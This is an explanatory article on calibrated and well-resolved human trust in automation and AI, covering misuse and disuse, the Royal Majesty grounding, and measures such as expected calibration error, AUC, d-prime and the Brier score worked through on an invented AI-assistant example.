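# Calibration and resolution of human trust in AI systems: why appropriate trust differs from maximal trust

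## Trust, reliance and reliability

Calibration and resolution measure how well a person's trust in a machine fits what the machine can do. Calibration concerns the general level of trust, and resolution concerns whether trust rises and falls with the machine's performance from case to case. Psychologists and engineers began studying the subject because of autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and later researchers on AI have kept most of their vocabulary. The practical problem is also much the same, since people sometimes follow machines that are failing and ignore machines that work.

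### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Because trust involves both uncertainty and vulnerability, nobody needs it to accept a sum they can check at a glance, or to use a system whose mistakes wouldn't harm them.

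A rival definition comes from research on organisations, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions. This makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, identify these as the two definitions that AI researchers cite most, and blame the double meaning for much confusion. Their example is a car's navigation system. A driver may sincerely say that she trusts it to find the best route at rush hour, and then stay on her usual road. She trusts the system by Lee and See's definition but not by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's.

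Lee and See's version is more useful because it allows for people who trust a system but don't use it, and for people who use a system they don't much trust. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. To connect trust to reliance, Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

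Reliance also depends strongly on self-confidence. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to choose manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the automatic controller, and to use the controller when they were unsure of themselves. People can also misjudge their own ability. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) tested people with automation that copied their own behaviour, and so performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

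People whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, but people who had other tasks at the same time missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better. The busy group may have trusted the automation too much. Lee and See allow that they may instead have been dividing their attention sensibly, given how rarely the system failed. The number of missed failures is consistent with both explanations.

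Questionnaires about trust and logs of what people did are poor guides to each other. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then neglected the automated aids more. An experiment that only counts how often people follow a system measures reliance, even if it is presented as a study of trust.

### Reliability

Reliability is how often the system is right, either overall or in a stated kind of case, and the user's opinion has no effect on it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, make the same distinction for AI, using the broader word "trustworthiness" for the system's property. They stress that neither trust nor trustworthiness determines the other, since people often trust models that don't deserve it, and there will be someone who won't trust even the best model.

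Trustworthiness includes more than reliability. Between people, it covers ability, integrity and goodwill. For machines, Lee and See list performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability is only part of performance, so a reliable system could still deserve suspicion on other grounds. Reliability is still useful because researchers can measure it and check whether a person's trust matches it.

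A system's measured reliability depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Bad weather or poor maintenance can make a normally dependable system unreliable, so a reliability figure means little unless the user knows which conditions it covers. A user who has only the overall figure may know very little about how reliable the system will be in her particular case.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) are the source of the usual names for the two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, much of which they attribute to false alarms. Both terms describe behaviour. The corresponding terms for attitudes are overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust, meaning less.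 Usage varies, though. Visser and colleagues, for instance, use "overtrust" for relying on a system when it is wrong.

Relying on automation is misuse when the person had, or could easily have had, good reason not to. A bad outcome doesn't prove misuse because, as Lee and See point out, it can be sensible to rely on automation knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the next day on a shoal off Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind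 or current. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship slowly west. When the ship ran aground, it was about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The crew had several ways of finding out:

- The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL", for dead reckoning and for the lack of a valid satellite position, for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant. All of them testified that they hadn't seen them.
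- They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour. This sounds like a check, except that they took the coordinates from the same GPS unit.
- The ship carried an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Nobody compared the two systems carefully enough to notice the gap.
- The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It worked by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and once both were making the same estimate from the same instruments, they agreed.

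As the ship neared land, signs of the error became harder to explain away. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but didn't confirm it by eye. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. According to the NTSB, the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, though Lee and See's short account gives 24.

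Trust probably explains a good part of this. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation among the probable causes, and thought they may have seen no need for a second source of position because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. But their trust is inferred from what they did, and other factors contributed to the same behavior. The warning was a few letters on a small screen, and nobody had connected the receiver to a louder alarm. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, notes that the company hadn't bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The second officer had learned the system from manuals, from watching colleagues and from using it under their supervision, and probably had very little experience of it going wrong.

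Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The case comes from Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of workplaces that were being computerised. Operators had previously run their plants largely by their senses. One told Zuboff that he used to know how a boiler was running from its sound and how the fire was burning from its colour, but now he had to work away from all of that. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects Zuboff's descriptions of how workers reacted. They felt vulnerable and no longer in control, and operators had a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data".

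The operators' distrust is understandable, because computerisation had removed the cues they could have used to check whether the computers were right. An operator who refuses to use a controller also gets little chance to learn that it works.

The mills are weaker evidence than the ship. Lee and See give the mills one sentence, with no figure for how well the controllers performed or what was lost by rejecting them, so it is hard to say how far the operators' trust fell short. Computerisation also led some workers to trust too much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of Zuboff's book, describes some workers who distrusted the computer and others who depended on it so completely that they couldn't recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. Raising everyone's trust might have helped the first group,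 but would have made the second group's overreliance worse.

### Two questions and an example

We can judge a person's trust in a system by whether they trust it the right amount overall and whether they trust it in the right cases.

The mill operators seem to have trusted the controllers too little across the board. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers would have been right to trust it a lot before leaving Bermuda. Their mistake was to keep trusting it just as much when its screen read "DR". Teaching them to be more suspicious of GPS in general might have saved the ship, but it would also have made them doubt good positions on every other voyage. Lee and See use the term calibration for whether the overall level of trust is right, and resolution and specificity for whether trust changes when reliability does.

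The two are easy to confuse, so a numerical example helps. Suppose an AI assistant answers 100 questions. It gets 57 of the 60 routine questions right, but only 18 of the 40 hard ones. Without its help, the person using it would get 70% of either kind right.

| Kind of question | Answers | Right | Assistant's reliability | Person working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 57 | 95% | 70% |
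| Hard | 40 | 18 | 45% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75% | 70% |

The assistant's reliability is the share of questions it answers correctly, which is 75% overall but higher or lower on each kind of question. The person's trust in an answer is how likely she would say it is to be right, if asked. Her reliance is whether she then uses the assistant's answer or her own.

The last column is included because reliance is always a choice between the system and an alternative. Wisniewski and colleagues show that a person can judge a navigation system accurately and still be wrong to follow it, because she underestimates how well she would do on her own. If the person in the example had been right 30% of the time, or 99%, the best way to use the same assistant would have been quite different.

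The figures are invented and simplify real situations in three ways. "Hard" means hard for the assistant, since the person does equally well on both kinds of question, but in practice a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The example also treats every wrong answer as equally serious, which is not true in medicine, for instance. Finally, the table separates routine questions from hard ones, but the person may not be able to tell which kind she is looking at.

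## Calibration: matching overall trust to overall reliability

The idea of calibration goes back to Muir (1987), who proposed a model of trust between people and machines to help calibrate users' trust in decision aids. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, put this model near the start of research on the subject. Lee and See, who took the idea from Muir and from Lee and Moray, define calibration as the "correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities".

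A graph of calibration puts the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Overtrust, which may lead to misuse, lies above the line, and undertrust, which may lead to disuse, lies below it. More trust is not better in itself. Someone who has almost no trust in a system that almost never works is on the line, and therefore well calibrated.

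The axes have no units, so anyone who wants to place a real person on the graph has to choose them and must also decide what a point represents, such as the person's average trust in the system or her trust in one group of its answers.

### Right on average, or right at every level

This choice gives two tests of calibration, which are easy to confuse. Medical statisticians distinguish them because they need to know whether to believe models that predict patients' risks. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use "mean calibration" for a model whose average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the disease. "Moderate calibration" is stricter and requires predicted and actual rates to match at each level of predicted risk. If the model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, then 10 in 100 of them should have or develop the disease.

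*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* expresses the stricter condition as a formula:

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r, for every r from 0 to 1

For trust in an AI assistant, S is how much a person trusts an answer, and Y is 1 if the answer is right. The formula then requires that 60% of the answers the person trusts at 60% are right, 90% of those trusted at 90%, and so on. If this condition holds, the person's average trust also matches the share of all answers that are right. The average can match even when the condition fails, because too much trust in some answers can cancel out too little trust in others.

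Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far someone is from meeting the stricter condition. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) attributes it to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The same calculation works for a person's trust. Sort the answers into groups, or "bins", according to how much she trusted them. For each bin, find the gap between her average trust and the share of answers that were right, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. Then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

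ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − trustₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accuracyₘ is the share of those that are right, and trustₘ is her average trust in them. A perfect score is 0. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the same formula with a model's confidence in place of the person's trust.

### Three users

Suppose three people use the assistant from the earlier example, with its 60 routine questions and 40 hard ones.

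| User | Trust in routine answers (95% right) | Trust in hard answers (45% right) | Average trust (75% right) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| C | 60% | 97.5% | 75% | 0.42 |

Because User B fully trusts all 100 answers, they go into one bin, where her trust is 1 and the accuracy is 0.75, so her ECE is 0.25. A user who trusted every answer at 50% would also have an ECE of 0.25, but she would be trusting too little instead of too much. ECE measures the size of the error, and comparing average trust with average accuracy shows its direction.

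User C's average trust is exactly right, because 60 answers at 60% and 40 at 97.5% average out at 75%. But her trust is 35 points too low on the routine answers and 52.5 points too high on the hard ones. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.525, or 0.42, which is worse than B's. Yet in a study that compared only averages, C would pass and B would fail. C might know enough about routine matters to quibble with the answers, but be impressed by long answers on subjects she doesn't know.

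C's ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. With ten bins of equal width, her two levels of trust fall into different bins and her ECE is 0.42. With two bins, split at 50%, both levels fall into the upper bin, the errors cancel, and her ECE is 0.

User A passes both tests because she trusts every answer at 75% and 75% of them are right, but she has no idea which ones are wrong. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that a predictor which always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best possible predictor. In the example, a user who trusted routine answers at 95% and hard ones at 45% would also have an ECE of 0. Calibration alone can't distinguish her from A, though she knows much more about the assistant.

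Van Calster and colleagues describe a standard that A would fail, "strong calibration", which requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the characteristics it uses. Here, those would include whether the question is routine or hard. They call this goal utopian, and it is probably even less realistic for people's trust than for medical models.

In small samples, calibration measures can favour A's approach. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster can often get a lower calibration error by always giving the base rate than by giving honest estimates. Honest estimates vary, which leaves fewer cases at each level, and chance alone then produces gaps between forecast and outcome. An experiment that scored participants on ECE alone could therefore reward them for giving the same number every time.

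Even so, getting the level right matters, because people act when a number crosses a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models were almost equally good at assigning higher risks to the patients who later fell ill, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Similarly, someone who follows an AI assistant whenever she thinks it is more likely than she is to be right will follow it too often if she overestimates its reliability.

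### Turning a rating into a percentage

A's trust is easy to compare with the assistant's accuracy because the example defines trust as a stated chance of being right. Many researchers instead use questionnaires that ask participants how much they agree with statements about the system, say from 1 to 7. A rating of 5 has no natural equivalent as a percentage. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, but 5 is also two thirds of the way from 1 to 7, which gives 67%. The participant's answer gives no reason to prefer either figure, and she may not have had a percentage in mind.

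Researchers who need a percentage have to invent a conversion. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that estimates people's trust while they use a system. It takes seven-point ratings of the system's reliability and predictability and starts from this formula:

0.5 + 0.2 × [(reliability − 4) + (predictability − 4)] / 6

Someone who gives the system top marks for both gets 0.7, and someone who gives it the lowest marks gets 0.3. If the designers had chosen 0.4 instead of 0.2, these scores would have been 0.9 and 0.1. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the same top marks would therefore indicate undertrust with a constant of 0.2 and overtrust with 0.4. The testbed limits this effect by giving ratings an effective weight of only about 15% in its final estimate and behaviour the rest, but the result then mostly measures reliance.

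Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to make trust questionnaire scores easier to interpret by matching them to verbal descriptions. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police and 227 about biometric payments. Participants watched a short video, filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire, and chose one of seven descriptions, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers then looked for the scores that separated one description from the next. In the payments study, some neighbouring descriptions had scores too close to tell apart, so the researchers merged the seven descriptions into four.

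Beltrão and colleagues treat moderate to high trust as the desirable range and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. The warning against aiming for the highest score is sensible, but the cut-offs don't test calibration because they aren't based on how often either system is right. Moderate trust would be far too much for a face-recognition system that was usually wrong. Beltrão and colleagues themselves say that scores need interpreting in relation to the particular system and its functions.

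Asking for a percentage avoids the conversion, and researchers probably can't calculate an ECE without one. However, Mehrotra and colleagues argue that questionnaires better capture trust as a nuanced belief, and a single probability leaves out most of what Lee and See mean by an attitude.

### Reliability for whom?

The reliability axis of the graph has problems too, because the assistant's 75% accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Suppose A changes jobs, and 90 of every 100 questions she asks are now hard. The assistant will get about half of the 100 right. Neither the assistant nor A's opinion of it has changed, but her trust of 75% is now 25 points too high, which makes her as badly calibrated as B was. If 90 of every 100 had been routine instead, the assistant would have been right 90% of the time and A would have trusted it too little.

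The same thing happens to medical models. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, and that university and regional hospitals may see quite different patients. They add that changes in treatment can upset a model's calibration over time. A published accuracy figure for an AI system has the same weakness, because it measures accuracy only on the questions in the test. If 60 people ask the assistant only routine questions and 40 ask only hard ones, all equally often, its average accuracy still matches the benchmark figure of 75%, but it is 95% for each person in the first group and 45% for each person in the second.

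A good overall match can also hide a poor match for a small group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* gives the example of a predictor that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are too few to affect the overall error much, but it would be unwise to use the predictor for their treatment.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. To measure calibration, someone has to know which outputs were correct, and the standard of correctness has to stay the same. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool recommends the left path as shorter, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Although the tool was right about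 the distance, that does little to settle whether following its advice was a good decision. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user believes or wants, and so change the standard by which she should judge it.

They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and it seems right to limit its use to those problems. A person can surely trust an AI system too much about whether to change careers, but nobody can calculate her ECE because there is no list of correct answers to compare her trust with.

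### How studies measure calibrated trust

Most research on "trust calibration" doesn't measure calibration in either sense. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's capabilities. They left out studies that only checked whether an explanation raised trust, because whether a rise is appropriate depends on how good the system is. This excluded various healthcare papers, many of which aimed to increase trust regardless of the system's abilities, and left only two medical papers in the review.

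Researchers most often compared people's trust in two systems and counted it as calibrated if people gave the more reliable system higher ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure is only relative. People who trusted a 60% reliable system at 90% and a 90% reliable one at 99% would count as calibrated, even though they overtrusted both.

Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, which has much the same flaw. If four systems were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, and someone's trust in them was 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% respectively, the correlation would be perfect even though the person trusted all four too much. Both methods test whether trust rises and falls with reliability, which is closer to resolution than to calibration.

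Eighteen of the 96 papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images a participant ought to delegate. At one level of reliability, for example, delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This gives an absolute standard for reliance rather than trust because, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, a participant may delegate more images just to save work.

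Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar mixture in 65 papers from 2012 to 2022. About 40% measured trust by self-report, 26% by behaviour and 20% by both, while the rest had no user study that measured it. The behavioural studies usually scored how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. That score depends heavily on whether people follow the AI in the right cases, so they can score low even if their overall level of trust is appropriate.

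More recent work hasn't obviously fixed this. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, found no formal calibration analysis in any of the six studies of AI advice they examined. The sample is very small, but the finding fits the larger reviews.

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned an experiment to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales, which to their knowledge nobody had done. Participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and choose what share of the work to give to an automated agent, Otto, which can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and participants report how much they trust Otto. The task makes the three scales easier to match, but Otto fails only by being too slow, never by sorting a piece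 wrongly. Players can see this slowness on the screen, whereas a wrong answer from an AI assistant may look just like a right one.

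## Resolution: trusting more where the system is more reliable

User A trusts all the assistant's answers at 75%. She is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. She lacks resolution, which Lee and See define as how precisely a person's trust "differentiates levels of automation capability". They credit the idea to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), who wrote about trust in decision aids.

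Resolution is poor on Lee and See's graph of trust against capability when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. Suppose someone uses four systems that are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% reliable, and trusts them at 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. She ranks them correctly, but her trust varies by only 15 points while their reliability varies by 60. She trusts the worst system 25 points too much and the best one 20 points too little. If she trusted them at 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, her resolution would be good because her trust would vary as much as their reliability, but she would still overtrust each system by 10 points.

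People's trust seems to vary less than the reliability of the systems they are judging. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude from their review that people can distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones without help, and generally trust the reliable ones more. In some of the experiments, though, participants trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable systems too little. The rating scale may explain part of this. Nobody can overtrust a 95% reliable system by more than 5 points, but they can undertrust it by up to 95 points, so careless or uncertain ratings will tend to lower the average.

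Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little. They suggest that people with high trust may be better at adjusting it to what the automation can do. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

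A participant may detect a failure because she is watching closely, so detecting failures doesn't show that she has adjusted her trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a more direct test by Pop and colleagues, in which participants who expected more of automation were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. However, this made their trust more appropriate only when reliability rose. On this evidence, a general warning to be suspicious of automation might do little to help people tell when suspicion is warranted.

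### Functional and temporal specificity

Lee and See use the term "specificity" to describe how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system and particular moments. Trust has high functional specificity if it reflects what each function or mode can do, rather than only what the system can do as a whole. It has high temporal specificity if it changes with moment-to-moment fluctuations in capability, rather than only with long-term changes.

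Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own, can vary widely in reliability from one function to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents used by the company's researchers succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), these estimates cover 1 August to 18 October and count only success without human intervention.

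A researcher who gave the agents equal numbers of the two tasks would see them succeed 52% of the time. If she trusted them at 52% on everything, she would be right on average, but 27 points too low on monitoring and 27 points too high on serving code. Trusting the agents more on both tasks would correct one error and worsen the other, and so would trusting them less. She needs to know that the agents are much better at monitoring than at serving code.

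The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. OpenAI cautioned about this in its comparison of March with October, and the same caution probably applies to comparisons between types of task. For example, if researchers gave agents only the easiest serving code, 25% would overstate what the agents could do with serving code in general.

Experience with human colleagues is an unreliable guide to these differences. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced AI models as "jagged" because they match experts on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A manager who has seen an employee solve a hard problem can usually trust him with an easy one in the same field. That inference is much weaker for a jagged model, so a user may have to learn how reliable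 it is at each function separately.

But people don't always judge each function separately. In an experiment by Holländer and colleagues, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants generally trusted a subsystem more than the whole system, but lost trust in the whole system when the subsystem failed. Walliser and colleagues found that a single inaccurate system led people to trust similar but independent systems less and check them more often.

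Some of this spillover is reasonable. If the same model writes the serving code and monitors the training run, a blunder in one task is some evidence about its reliability in the other. Spillover between independent systems is harder to justify, unless the user has reason to think they share a flaw.

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers trusted the GPS receiver as much after its antenna cable came apart as before, so their trust lacked temporal specificity. Lee and See's term also covers adjusting trust when the situation changes, which can happen before the system fails. For example, a driver who knows that her car's lane-keeping system works badly in snow can trust it less as soon as it starts to snow.

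In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues discuss, participants reacted rather slowly to changes in reliability. They saw automation that fell from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than automation that had been at 80% throughout. When reliability rose, their opinion of it rose by less. Participants were therefore judging the automation partly by its history. Lu and Sarter similarly found that once a system had recovered from a short drop in reliability, people trusted it more if the drop had been small than if it had been large.

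An AI system's capabilities can also change over months. EconoTimes reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%, although researchers may have changed what they assigned. Even trust with low temporal specificity should follow a change this slow. But a researcher who tried the agents in March, was disappointed and never tried them again would have no way to notice the change.

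Trust can be specific and still have poor resolution. A researcher who trusted the agents at 55% for monitoring and 50% for serving code would be distinguishing between the functions, as specificity requires, but her trust would differ by only 5 points when the agents' reliability differs by 54.

### Steeper trust and better-informed trust

We can compare the ways of measuring resolution using three more users of the AI assistant. The assistant is right on 95% of routine questions and 45% of hard ones. All three users can tell routine questions from hard ones.

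- User D trusts routine answers at 95% and hard ones at 45%.
- User E trusts them at 100% and 65%.
- User F trusts them at 100% and 80%.

A would trust the assistant as D does if she learned to recognise hard questions and how often the assistant gets them right. D's calibration is also less sensitive than A's to the mix of questions. When A changed jobs and 90 of every 100 questions became hard, her trust was 25 points too high. In A's new job, D's average trust would fall to 50% without any change in her opinion of the assistant, because more of the answers would be ones she trusts at 45%. The assistant would get 50% right, so she would still be calibrated.

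Resolution in Lee and See's sense is roughly the slope of a line on their graph, the change in trust divided by the change in reliability. Reliability differs by 50 points between routine and hard questions. D's trust also differs by 50 points, so her slope is 1. E's slope is 0.7 and F's is 0.4 because their trust differs by less than 50 points. A's slope is 0 because A trusts the system equally on both kinds of question.

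Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, measured something very similar, which they called trust sensitivity. They varied the reliability of the automation each participant used and measured how much the participant's trust changed with it. Wischnewski and colleagues note that Merritt and colleagues recognised that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting, and may then rely on the automation poorly.

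For example, someone who trusted routine answers at 100% and hard ones at 0% would have a slope of 2, twice D's. She would know no more about the assistant than D does, because both have simply noticed that some questions are hard. Anyone can raise their slope by making their ratings more extreme, without learning more about which answers are right.

Users with the same slope can also differ in consistency. F never trusts a hard answer more than a routine one. Suppose another user has the same slope because her trust averages 80% for routine answers and 60% for hard ones. If her trust in individual answers varies widely with her mood or with how well the assistant writes, she will trust many hard answers more than many routine ones.

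Measures of separation avoid both problems. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The assistant's 75 right and 25 wrong answers make 1,875 pairs, which D would judge as follows:

- In 1,254 pairs, the right answer is routine and the wrong one is hard, so D trusts the right one more.
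- In 54 pairs, the right answer is hard and the wrong one is routine, so she trusts the wrong one more.
- In the other 567, both answers are of the same kind and she trusts them equally. Each of these ties counts as half.

Her AUC is therefore (1,254 + 283.5) / 1,875, or 0.82. E, F and the user with the slope of 2 also get 0.82, because AUC depends only on the order in which people rank answers. A and B, who trust every answer equally, get 0.5. C trusts hard answers more than routine ones and gets 0.18, which means that when one answer is correct and another is wrong, she more often places greater trust in the wrong one.

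AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't show whether their range is narrow. Someone who trusted routine answers at 76% and hard ones at 75% would also have an AUC of 0.82. Her ratings would contain the same information as D's, and a researcher could recover it by spreading them out. But that information might be of little use to her, because people often act on whether their trust crosses a threshold, and a threshold will rarely fall between 75% and 76%.

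Psychologists also measure separation with d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people distinguish signals from noise. To calculate it, choose a cut-off and count every answer above it as trusted. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the person trusts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that she trusts. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

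The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a cut-off of 70%, D trusts 76% of the right answers (57 of 75) and 12% of the wrong ones (3 of 25). Her d-prime is z(0.76) − z(0.12) = 0.71 + 1.17 = 1.88. If her trust had nothing to do with which answers were right, the two rates would be about the same and d-prime would be near 0.

D-prime is meant to separate how well people discriminate from how ready they are to say yes. Someone who becomes generally more trusting will have more hits and more false alarms, which can leave d-prime unchanged. This works if trust in right answers and trust in wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Real ratings may instead cluster on a few values, as F's do. At a cut-off of 70%, F trusts everything and shows no separation, but at 90% she has the same d-prime as D. AUC uses every cut-off,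 so it is probably the safer choice when a study collects ratings on a scale.

### Combining calibration and resolution

AUC gives no information about calibration, and ECE gives D and A the same perfect score. The Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950 and forecasters use to judge predictions such as the chance of rain, covers both. For trust in an AI assistant, it is the average squared difference between trust and outcome:

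Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (trustᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

A little algebra shows how calibration and resolution contribute. Take a group of answers that someone trusts equally, at level t, and suppose that a share a of them are right. Each right answer has a squared error of (t − 1)² and each wrong one has a squared error of t². The average for the group is:

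a(t − 1)² + (1 − a)t² = (t − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (t − a)² is the squared gap between trust and reliability, which the person could remove by setting t equal to a. The term a(1 − a) is the variance of the outcomes within the group. She can reduce this variance only by telling the more reliable answers in the group from the less reliable ones, because it doesn't depend on t.

Now average over all the groups. Let wₖ be the share of all answers that fall in group k, and let ā be the share of all answers that are right. The average variance within the groups equals the variance of all the outcomes, ā(1 − ā), minus the variance between the groups. So:

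Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(tₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus outcome variance. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) introduced this three-part division, though Murphy called calibration error "reliability". Calibration error here averages squared gaps, whereas ECE averages the gaps without squaring them. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy differs from the overall average. Murphy noted that this measure of resolution wasn't equivalent to the one in the original partition, so the word has had more than one meaning even in forecasting.

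In the example, the outcome variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, whoever is using the assistant. For any user who gives routine and hard answers different levels of trust, resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.75)², or 0.06. The results for all six users are:

| User | Trust in routine / hard answers | Slope | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
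| A | 75% / 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| B | 100% / 100% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 60% / 97.5% | −0.75 | 0.184 | 0.06 | 0.311 | 0.18 |
| D | 95% / 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.1275 | 0.82 |
| E | 100% / 65% | 0.7 | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.145 | 0.82 |
| F | 100% / 80% | 0.4 | 0.0505 | 0.06 | 0.178 | 0.82 |

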